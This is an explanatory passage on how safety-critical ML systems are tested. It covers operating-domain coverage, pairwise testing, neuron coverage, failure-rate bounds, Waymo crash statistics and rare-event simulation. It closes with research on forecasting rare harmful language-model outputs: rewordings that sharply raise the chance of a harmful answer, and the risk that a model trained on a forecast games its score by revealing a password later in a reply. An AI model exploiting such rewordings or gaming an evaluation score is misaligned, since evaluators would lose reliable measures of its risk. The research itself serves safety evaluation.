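Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying tools or methods for meeting them. A research project for the agency tested many candidate methods. Its final report, MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), concludes that most were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness and that all need careful expert analysis. The concept paper is guidance and not yet law.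 EASA proposed formal specifications in November 2025, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation.

### Dividing the operating domain into bins

A more concrete procedure comes from the German Aerospace Center. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, proposed five steps, which an engineer could apply to a pedestrian detector like this:

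1. Group related parameters. The type and intensity of rain or snow can become a single "precipitation" parameter, provided that this doesn't hide a dangerous difference.
2. Work out which parameters depend on each other. Some links follow from physics, while others appear only as patterns in data.
3. Remove combinations that can't occur or can't cause harm, such as snow at 35 °C.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more for safety.
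5. Check which combinations of bins contain at least one executed test, and list the empty ones. Write tests for those and repeat until none is empty.

They tried the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe each situation.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the other aircraft relative to one's own | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
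| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 kinds | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the bin counts gives 55,296,000 combinations. Keeping only one bin each for the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice leaves 192,000.

Physics then removes many of the rest. A near collision requires the aircraft to come within 100 feet of each other in height. If the other aircraft flies level, the gap can close by at most 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second. With t seconds left, only gaps up to this size matter:

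largest relevant gap = 100 + 53t feet, up to the limit of 1,500 feet

With 10 seconds left, that is about 630 feet. Stefani and colleagues also removed situations in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

They then checked 1.97 million data points from their earlier simulations. These covered only 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant ones (2.62%). More than two thirds of the combinations covered were therefore irrelevant under the method. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, but the result shows that the number of tests is a poor measure of how much of a domain they cover.

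Stefani and colleagues state that their constraints discard no safety-relevant combination, but this depends on the other aircraft flying level. If it can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet a minute, the limit with 10 seconds left rises to about 1,170 feet, so the method would have removed dangerous situations. They give the formula for this case but didn't need it for their scenarios. Removing aircraft that are moving apart is also risky when the system under test gives the pilot orders. A faulty network might order a descending pilot to climb back towards the other aircraft, and a tester who skipped those situations would miss the fault.

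A bin counts as covered after a single test, whatever the result. One image of a child at dusk in the rain covers its bin even if the detector misses the child. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this and call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. An evaluator should ask for the number of tests and failures in each bin, not just the share of bins that contain a test.

The method also needs parameters that engineers can measure or rank, such as light or distance. It doesn't handle pure categories, and several of these are important in a pedestrian detector's domain, including clothing type and whether someone uses a wheelchair.

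### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Even a short list of parameters can produce too many combinations to test. Ten parameters with five values each have 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. *Combinatorial testing* reduces the number of tests by requiring only that every pair of values from different parameters occurs together in at least one test. For example, some test must combine "child" with "dusk", and some test must combine "dusk" with "rain", but no test has to combine all three.

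Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover. A single test has one value for each parameter, so it covers 45 of these pairs of values. At least 1,125/45 = 25 tests are needed.

In this case 25 tests are not quite enough. With exactly 25, every pair of values would have to occur exactly once, so no two tests could share more than one value. Each value of a parameter would occur in five tests, which gives 10 pairs of tests that share that value and 50 for all five values. Ten parameters would therefore need 500 different pairs of tests, but 25 tests form only 300. So 25 tests can be enough for at most six parameters, and ten parameters need somewhat more, though still a tiny fraction of the 9.8 million possible combinations.

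Covering all triples takes more tests. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten parameters and 125 combinations of values for each, so the tester has 15,000 triples to cover and needs at least 125 tests.

A claim to have covered all pairs of parameter values is easy to check by counting. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* describes six parameters with 2,430 combinations and says that 25 scenarios cover every pair. But six kinds of pedestrian and five crossing angles form 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of them, so at least five are missing. For example, only four of the runs used the construction worker, so he can't have crossed at all five angles.

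### When pairs or triples are enough

Covering all pairs reveals every failure that depends on only two of the listed parameters, provided the system fails whenever those two values occur together. Covering all triples does the same for failures that depend on three. The case for stopping there rests on studies, cited in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), which found that testing combinations of two to four inputs reveals more than 90% of software failures.

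Those studies concern conventional software, where there is good reason to expect this. A mistake in a condition such as "if the sensor has failed and the last message was late" appears when both parts are true, and few lines of code contain more than three or four conditions.

A neural network has no such lines. It adds up many small influences, so a failure may need many mild difficulties at once. Suppose a detector gives a clearly visible person a confidence of 1.0 and subtracts 0.12 for each of five difficulties: dusk, rain, dark clothes, distance and a partly hidden body. With a threshold of 0.5, it still finds a person under any four of them, at 0.52, but misses one under all five, at 0.40. Each difficulty can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. A tester could run the 16 with an even number of difficulties, which cover every combination of any four, and the detector would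 pass every test.

Interactions can also be harder to predict than in this example. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) shows simulated scenes with a car and a pedestrian. When the car and the pedestrian's trousers were both white, the detector found the pedestrian but missed the car. When only the type of car changed, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. This supports testing combinations, since testing pedestrians and cars separately could overlook the problem. A few images can't show how many parameters a typical failure involves.

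Wan and Wang (2026) make a more direct comparison in *M3-Test*, using models that answer questions about images. They altered the image in five ways and the text of the question in five ways, each at four strengths, and ran all 400 resulting combinations for each question. They could then check how many problems a smaller test suite would have found.

For two models from the Qwen family, more than a quarter of the questions that passed every test with a single alteration failed with some combination of two alterations. A suite of 25 tests covering every pair of settings found 53–57% of these vulnerable questions. Testing the strongest alterations first found 65–68% in the same number of tests. Ordering the tests by where other models had failed found about 80%.

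The result undermines the idea that covering pairs is a good stopping point for any learned system, although these models aren't pedestrian detectors and typing errors have no equivalent on the road. EASA asks developers to evaluate a trained model's performance over all pairs of ODD parameters, which is a sensible minimum. A manufacturer with a limited test budget should also use what it knows about earlier failures, including those of other detectors.

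### Counting units inside the network

Testers can count what happens inside the model instead of counting conditions in the world. The idea comes from ordinary software, where statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests have executed. A test can't expose a fault in a statement it never executes. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) restates the usual argument that covering more statements makes finding a fault more likely.

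Statement coverage is useless for a typical neural network, which runs the same code on every image. Pei and colleagues therefore introduced *neuron coverage* along with their DeepXplore search tool. It counts how many of the network's units the tests have switched on:

neuron coverage = units whose output exceeds t for at least one test input / all units

Suppose a network has four units, whose outputs are 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.3 for one image and 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.4 for another. With the threshold t at 0.5, the two images together switch on the first two units, so coverage is 50%. With t at 0.25, they also switch on the fourth, so coverage is 75%.

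The threshold t can change coverage so much that a reported figure means little without it. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, measured coverage for a detector that finds people in crowds. Coverage on the same test images was 64.81% with t at 0.25 and 2.55% with t at 0.75.

Later measures are finer. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several, most of which use the range of outputs that each unit produced on the training data. *K-multisection coverage* divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many the tests reach. If a unit's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, test outputs of 1, 3 and 3.5 reach two of the five sections. *Boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the range, such as 12.

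*Surprise adequacy*, which Jinhan Kim and others proposed in 2019, measures how unusual a test input is compared with the training data. One version estimates how densely the training images fill the region of the network's internal features where the new input lies, so a low density means high surprise. Another version uses distances:

surprise = a / b

A new input's surprise is a divided by b, where a is the distance from the input's features to those of the nearest training image with the label the network gives the input, and b is the distance from that training image to the nearest one with a different label. If a is 3 and b is 6, the surprise is 0.5. The surprise is larger when the input is far from training examples of its predicted class, or when those examples are close to another class.

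To turn this into coverage, the tester divides a range of surprise values into equal intervals and calculates the share that contain at least one test. With ten intervals between 0 and 2, inputs with surprises of 0.1, 0.5, 0.55 and 1.3 fill three of them, so coverage is 30%. The scores resemble those that a monitor uses to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but the tester uses them to spread tests from familiar inputs to strange ones. The tester has to choose the upper limit of the range, and noise can have a high surprise value without resembling anything on a road.

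### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

These measures are useful if test sets with higher coverage reveal more failures, or if models that pass such test sets are more robust. Most studies that checked have found neither effect.

Pavlitskaya and colleagues summarise the earlier work, which used mostly small image classifiers. Fabrice Harel-Canada and others found in 2020 that taking neuron coverage into account led to fewer failing inputs. Zenan Li and others had found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural images in it. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared 100 networks, and those with high coverage were not necessarily more robust to attacks.

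Pavlitskaya and colleagues then ran their own experiment on person detection. They altered images, for example by changing the brightness or mirroring them, and kept those that sharply reduced the detector's average precision. For some models they kept only the images that also raised coverage. They retrained the detector with the selected images and measured how much its score improved.

| Test images | Coverage had to rise | Coverage ignored |
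|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Corrupted, for example by noise or fog | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Altered by an attack | 60.3% | 63.5% |

Selecting images by coverage gave no clear benefit. The evidence that it did worse is weak, because the right-hand column averages only two models and the results of individual models overlap. The experiment also compared each altered image only with its own original. An altered image can switch on more units than its original without switching on any that the rest of the test set has missed, so the experiment didn't fully test whether coverage helps in building a varied test set.

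Another of their measurements, which is harder to explain away, shows that neuron coverage can stay almost the same when a detector performs much worse. Corrupting the images lowered the original detector's average precision by about two fifths, from 43.5% to 25.3%, but lowered neuron coverage only from 64.8% to 63.7% with t at 0.25.

One reason may be that a unit doesn't correspond to a single behaviour. Suppose a unit responds to vertical edges. If a lamp post activates it, it then counts as tested, although nobody has checked how it contributes to recognising a child. Failures may depend on the pattern across many units, which neuron coverage doesn't measure.

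Defenders of coverage measures reply that much of the criticism rests on the crudest measures and on attacks, which deliberately produce unusual patterns. *NPC* (2022) proposes a finer measure based on the paths through a network that lead to its decisions. It also found that neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of natural errors in a test set, but didn't always rise with attacks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that reports several measures to help developers judge their tests and inspect the model.

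This modest use is reasonable because if no test image activates a group of units, engineers have a reason to find out what would. But the result in *NPC* shows only that adding failures can raise coverage. It doesn't show that few failures remain once coverage is high, which a manufacturer would need to establish to use 95% neuron coverage as evidence of safety.

### When the list omits what matters

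Measures of the operating domain are easier to interpret, but they depend on people naming the right parameters. Suppose engineers describe a pedestrian detector's domain by light, weather, distance, walking direction and age, which gives 600 combinations. The detector passes a test in each one, but the pedestrian always wears the same plain clothes. Coverage is 100%, including all pairs and triples, yet the car could still fail to brake for someone wearing reflective strips, as two of the three cars in the IIHS tests did.

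If the engineers then add "reflective strips: yes or no", the number of combinations doubles to 1,200 and coverage falls to 50%, although neither the car nor the tests have changed.

EASA relies on experts in the system and its model to review whether the parameters and their ranges are correct and complete. That should catch obvious omissions, but reviewers who judge by human eyesight may still leave out reflective strips. Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too heavily on such a human description leads to "false confidence". Stefani and colleagues accept a related limit of their method. Covering the written domain doesn't ensure even coverage of what the model has learned, because inputs that look different to people can have similar representations inside a network, and inputs that look similar can have very different ones.

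Engineers can reduce the risk by varying factors they haven't listed. If they test the 600 combinations on recorded scenes of many different people instead of one standard mannequin, and 1% of those people wear reflective strips, about six tests will include the strips. A failure in one of these tests would puzzle the engineers at first, since the detector succeeds in similar conditions, but it would give them a reason to investigate.

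They can also start from the model. The MLEAP Consortium recommends using the written domain to plan what data to collect, and the trained model's behaviour to find what the plan missed. For example, engineers could group the images of missed pedestrians by the network's internal features and look for something the images in each group share. If most people in one group wear reflective strips, the engineers have found a new parameter. Ryan and McDermid consider it a substantial challenge to translate the model's internal terms into real-world ones. A group of missed pedestrians may have nothing in common that a person can recognise. The search also can't find a condition that never occurs in the collected images.

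## From a finite number of tests to a failure rate

Coverage measures show which conditions the tests have reached, but an evaluator also needs to know how often the system will still fail on the road. The evaluator can estimate this failure rate statistically without a complete list of conditions, as long as the tests are a random sample of what the car will meet.

### The bound for tests without a failure

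Suppose a detector has the same probability p of missing a person in every encounter, and engineers test it on n encounters that they choose at random and independently. The probability that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could plausibly be after a perfect result, the engineers look for the value at which such a result would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

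p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the engineers can state with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than about 0.3% of people. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million encounters without a miss.

"95% confidence" means that a detector with a miss rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that 95% of the detectors that pass are better than the bound. If a company tests 1,000 prototypes that all miss 0.3% of people, about 50 will pass, even though none of those 50 is better than the bound.

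The approximation is accurate only when n is fairly large. For the four simulated runs in which SMIRK stopped for the construction worker, the exact formula gives a bound of 53%, so those runs are compatible with a system that hits him half the time. Tests that include failures still give a bound, but it is higher, at about 4.7/n with one failure and 6.3/n with two.

### How far a driverless car has to drive

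In 2013, US road traffic killed 32,719 people, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles (161 million km) driven. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. If each mile counts as a test, the answer is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

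Showing that driverless cars are better than human drivers can take much longer. RAND put the distance needed to show a 20% improvement at 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and cars that are 20% safer would cause about 44. A count of 44 typically varies by chance by about its square root, 6.6. The gap of 11 deaths is about 1.65 times that variation, just enough for 95% confidence.

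*Automated Driving System Safety* criticises this method because it assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With no deaths, for example, the square root is zero, so the result would appear certain.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars went on sale. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered over 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's safety page gives 220.6 million through March 2026. The fleet averaged about 3.6 million miles a week between those dates, and at that pace it probably passed 275 million in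 the summer of 2026.

That distance is enough only if nobody dies in the course of it. Waymo gives no separate result for fatal crashes because its mileage is still too low for statistical significance. Even 220.6 million miles without a death would only put an upper bound of 1.36 deaths per 100 million miles on the rate, which is above the 2024 US average of 1.20. That average is also a poor comparison because it includes freeways, which Waymo's safety data excludes.

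Less severe crashes are common enough to compare with those of human drivers. In a June 2026 post, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any reported injury. Its safety page lists 6 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 81 expected for human drivers.

Chance can't explain that gap, since the 95% upper limit for a count of 6 is about 12. The figure of 81 includes an upward correction for human crashes that nobody reported to the police, but without that correction it would still be about 55. Waymo is reporting on its own product, but it uses crash reports that all such companies must file with NHTSA, and it publishes the data so that others can check the results.

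The figures describe a whole driving system with several kinds of sensor, so they don't measure how well a camera detector performs alone. Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote worker in difficult or rare situations. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see the figures as limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

### When the bound doesn't hold

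The 3/n bound requires independent tests, as does the guarantee that Blohm and colleagues derive for sampled local checks. Successive video frames are not independent, because a detector that misses someone in one image will probably miss them in the next. If each person stays in view for three seconds and appears in 90 images, 1,000 encounters produce 90,000 images but at most 1,000 independent tests. The engineers have fewer tests if many of the encounters come from the same street on the same evening. Dividing 3 by 90,000 therefore gives a bound, 0.003%, that is too low.

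The bound also applies only to one fixed version of the system. Delseny and colleagues limit their white paper to models that finish learning before the system enters service, but manufacturers replace such models with new versions. If a fleet drives 3.6 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks, each version covers 14.4 million miles. Even with no deaths, the bound for each version would be about 21 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the US average.

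Waymo combines results from all its software versions. It points out that studies of older safety technology do the same and even combine data from different manufacturers. It also says it assesses each new version separately before release. Combining versions is reasonable for finding out whether the fleet has reduced crashes so far. To apply the result to the next version, an evaluator needs evidence that the update has not made anything worse.

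Repeated testing can also produce a misleading pass. A detector that misses 0.3% of people has about a 5% chance of completing a series of 1,000 encounters without a miss. If the engineers respond to each failed series by making a change that has no effect and testing on 1,000 new encounters, they have a better than even chance of a perfect series within 14 attempts. An evaluator should ask about the failed series as well.

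Finally, the tests have to match the conditions of use. Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no significant snowfall. The failure rate measured there is not direct evidence of how its cars would handle a pedestrian in snow, however many miles they drive.

### Weighting results by how often conditions occur

If engineers know how often each condition occurs in use, they can correct for tests that contain the wrong mix. A list of conditions with their frequencies is an *operational profile*, and the overall failure rate is

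failure rate = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of encounters that take place in condition i and pᵢ is the failure rate in that condition.

In the earlier example, a child in the rain at night makes up one in 5,000 encounters. If the detector is tested on 500 such images and 10,000 images of other encounters, and misses 50 of the children and 100 of the other people, its raw miss rate is 150 out of 10,500, or 1.43%. Weighting each group by how often it occurs gives 10% × 1/5,000 + 1% × 4,999/5,000, or about 1.00%. The extra images hardly affect the weighted rate, but they show that the detector misses one child in ten in those conditions.

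Waymo's figures show how much the mix can matter. The table gives crashes with any reported injury per million miles.

| Area | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 80.6 | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| San Francisco | 67.1 | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.70 | 3.35 | 79% |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.93 | 6.60 | 86% |
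| All | 220.6 | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |

San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 56% of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. For Phoenix and Los Angeles alone, the reduction is about 68%. In a city that resembles those two, the reduction would probably be closer to 68% than to 82%.

Waymo adjusts the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't yet adjust for the time of day because the available data on human driving isn't broken down by hour.

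A low average can also hide a high risk for one group. SMIRK, for example, met its limit for missed pedestrians on average but missed about 8% of the images of a construction worker. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) argues that concentrations of risk and the transfer of risk from some people to others matter to safety, as well as the net failure rate.

### Testing dangerous conditions more often

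Most random tests are easy cases. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, gives the example of one car following another. At most distances and speeds, the cars don't collide even if the one in front brakes hard, so random tests may produce too few collisions to estimate their probability. *Rare-event simulation* runs the dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality, then corrects the estimate for this.

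The most common version is *importance sampling*. For k simulated encounters, the estimate is

failure rate = (1/k) × Σ (frequency in reality / frequency in the tests), summed over the failures

Suppose one real encounter in 10,000 involves someone in dark clothes who steps out from behind a van at night. The engineers run 1,000 simulations and use this situation in half of them. They weight each failure in it by the situation's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, which is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 0.0002. If the car fails in 40 of these 500 runs and in none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 8 in a million. Random testing would need about 125,000 runs on average to find one such failure.

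That estimate is much less certain than it looks. The 500 ordinary runs produced no failures, but that only limits the failure rate in ordinary encounters to at most 0.6%, 750 times the estimate. A single failure among them would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the estimate to about 0.2%. The method works well when engineers already know where the failures are, but they must still test everything else often enough to rule out failures there.

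Another version, *multilevel splitting*, approaches the failure in steps. The engineers might find that the gap to the pedestrian falls below 3 metres in 1% of runs. They start many new runs from those situations and find that the gap falls below 1 metre in 2% of them. They then start more runs from there, and 5% end in a collision. Multiplying the three rates gives a collision rate of one in 100,000, although the engineers never had to find an event rarer than 1 in 100 in any step.

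### Conditions that have not appeared yet

Importance sampling needs the real frequency of each condition, which is unavailable for a condition that nobody has seen. Engineers can still estimate how often unseen conditions will appear, using a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If they have recorded N scenes and N₁ of them show a condition that appears nowhere else in the recordings, then

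probability that the next scene shows a new condition ≈ N₁/N

If 40 of 10,000 recorded scenes each show a condition that appears in no other scene, the next scene has about a 0.4% chance of showing a new condition. This is because a recorded scene picked at random and treated as the newest would have a 40 in 10,000 chance of showing a condition absent from the other 9,999.

The 3/n bound implies that a condition occurring in 3 of every 10,000 scenes would have had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Most of the missing conditions are therefore probably rarer than that. It would take at least 13 of them to make up 0.4% of scenes, and there may be thousands.

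The estimate depends on how people divide scenes into conditions. For example, "person with an umbrella" will appear many times as a single condition, but splitting it by umbrella colour will create many more conditions that appear only once, which will raise the estimate. The method also assumes that the next scene comes from the same streets and seasons as the recorded ones.

The 0.4% also doesn't measure how harmful the new conditions are. They might all be unusual hats that don't affect the detector, or they might include people it can't detect at all. In ISO 21448's terms, the estimate combines unknown scenarios that are hazardous with those that are not.

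### Whether fixing failures lowers the rate

Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on driverless car safety, argues that finding and fixing failures may achieve very little if the failures have many rare causes, as with the earlier detector that failed in 1,000 different scenarios. His slides for a NASA workshop (Koopman, 2018) compare two cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Engineers test both cars for a billion miles.

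The first car has 100 kinds of surprise. Each kind appears about ten times in the tests, and with luck the engineers fix them all. The second car has 100,000 kinds, each of which occurs once every 100 billion miles. Fixing the 1% that appear in the tests only raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

A distribution has a *heavy tail* when many rare kinds together account for much of the total. Halving the second car's rate would take about 69 billion miles of testing, or more than 300 years for a fleet that drives 3.6 million miles a week. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide about the real world, and the argument doesn't establish which car is more realistic.

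Engineers can investigate this by applying the Good–Turing estimate to failures instead of scenes. In Koopman's second example, about 990 kinds of failure would appear exactly once in a billion miles. Dividing 990 by a billion miles gives 0.99 new failures per million miles, the rate remaining after all the fixes. In the first example, almost no failure would appear only once, so the estimate would be close to zero. Because this version counts only failures, harmless novelty does not affect it. It still relies on judgement about which failures are of the same kind, and on fixes that work without causing new failures.

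One reply to Koopman's argument is that engineers don't have to wait for a crash. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a safety argument in which the manufacturer watches its cars closely, reports unusual situations, and responds to near misses before a similar case causes harm.

This could help a great deal even with a heavy tail. If each kind of surprise in Koopman's second example also caused 20 near misses for every unsafe event, a billion miles would reveal about 19% of the kinds instead of 1%. Fixing enough of them to halve the rate would then take about 3.3 billion miles instead of 69 billion. A fleet ten times the size of Waymo's could drive the 3.3 billion miles in under two years.

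Koopman and colleagues warn that one cause may trigger rare cases in many cars at once. If a city holds its first carnival since the cars arrived, hundreds of them may meet people in costume on the same afternoon, before any engineer has seen the first near miss. A car must also recognise a near miss to report it, which it may fail to do if it never detected the pedestrian.

Another reply is to let a person help when the car encounters something strange. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* calls remote assistance "the unlikely hero" but urges companies to take its effectiveness more seriously. His example of a possible edge case is a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots among reflections of red lights. A remote worker could easily recognise the child, but can help only if the car detects the problem and can stop safely while it waits for an answer.

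### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A detector that passes a test can still come close to failing. If its threshold is 0.5, a confidence of 0.51 for a real person is much closer to a miss than a confidence of 0.99. Language model researchers have used such differences to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model can give different answers to the same query. They call the probability that a query produces a given unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A query that usually gets a refusal may still have a small one. Their method has four steps:

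1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set.
2. Convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

For example, suppose an evaluation set has 1,000 queries, and on the line, one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.0001 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, which corresponds to a p of 0.02. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to produce the behaviour about 2% of the time.

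Jones and colleagues tested this on queries, written by a language model, that ask how to make dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

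The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore often useful but sometimes badly wrong, and the user can't tell which from the forecast alone. Jones and colleagues also tested it only up to about a thousand times as many queries as it was given, whereas public models answer billions.

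The forecast assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the evaluation set. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of conversations, measuring the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models.

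They divide the error into random noise, curvature where the method assumes a straight line, and rare kinds of input that the evaluation set lacks. In one experiment, optimised attacks make up 0.32% of prompts. An evaluation set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, and the line then reflects only the milder prompts. Drawing the evaluation set from only the mildest kind of prompt raised the squared error from 3.08 to 13.83.

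Small differences in wording can matter as much as new kinds of query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make harmful answers more likely. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%.

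Angell and colleagues also report that estimates on some queries accurately predict the worst risk on unseen ones. But they made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly chose 30% of the rewordings for evaluation, so almost every "unseen" query was a rewording of a request already in the evaluation set. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of known requests, but is weak evidence about new requests.

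Measuring the elicitation probabilities takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When they took only the model's most likely reply to each, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 random replies per request, 74% got at least one. To reduce the number of replies needed, they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, so answers that the alteration made more likely count for less. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method requires access to the model's internals and a second model to judge which answers are harmful, and the judge can be wrong.

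Other researchers are adapting more of the methods engineers use for rare physical events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of multilevel splitting and aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) concentrates on partly written answers that seem to be leading to the rare behaviour, and describes the field as still at an early stage.

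Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split the training tasks into a small evaluation set and a large "deployment" set, then train the model to reduce the forecast's error on the large set. In their two main experiments, this lowered the worst risk and reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model must keep a password secret and about 14 in a simulated maze with traps.

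A model trained this way could improve its score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first word fragment of the reply, so the model could learn to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.
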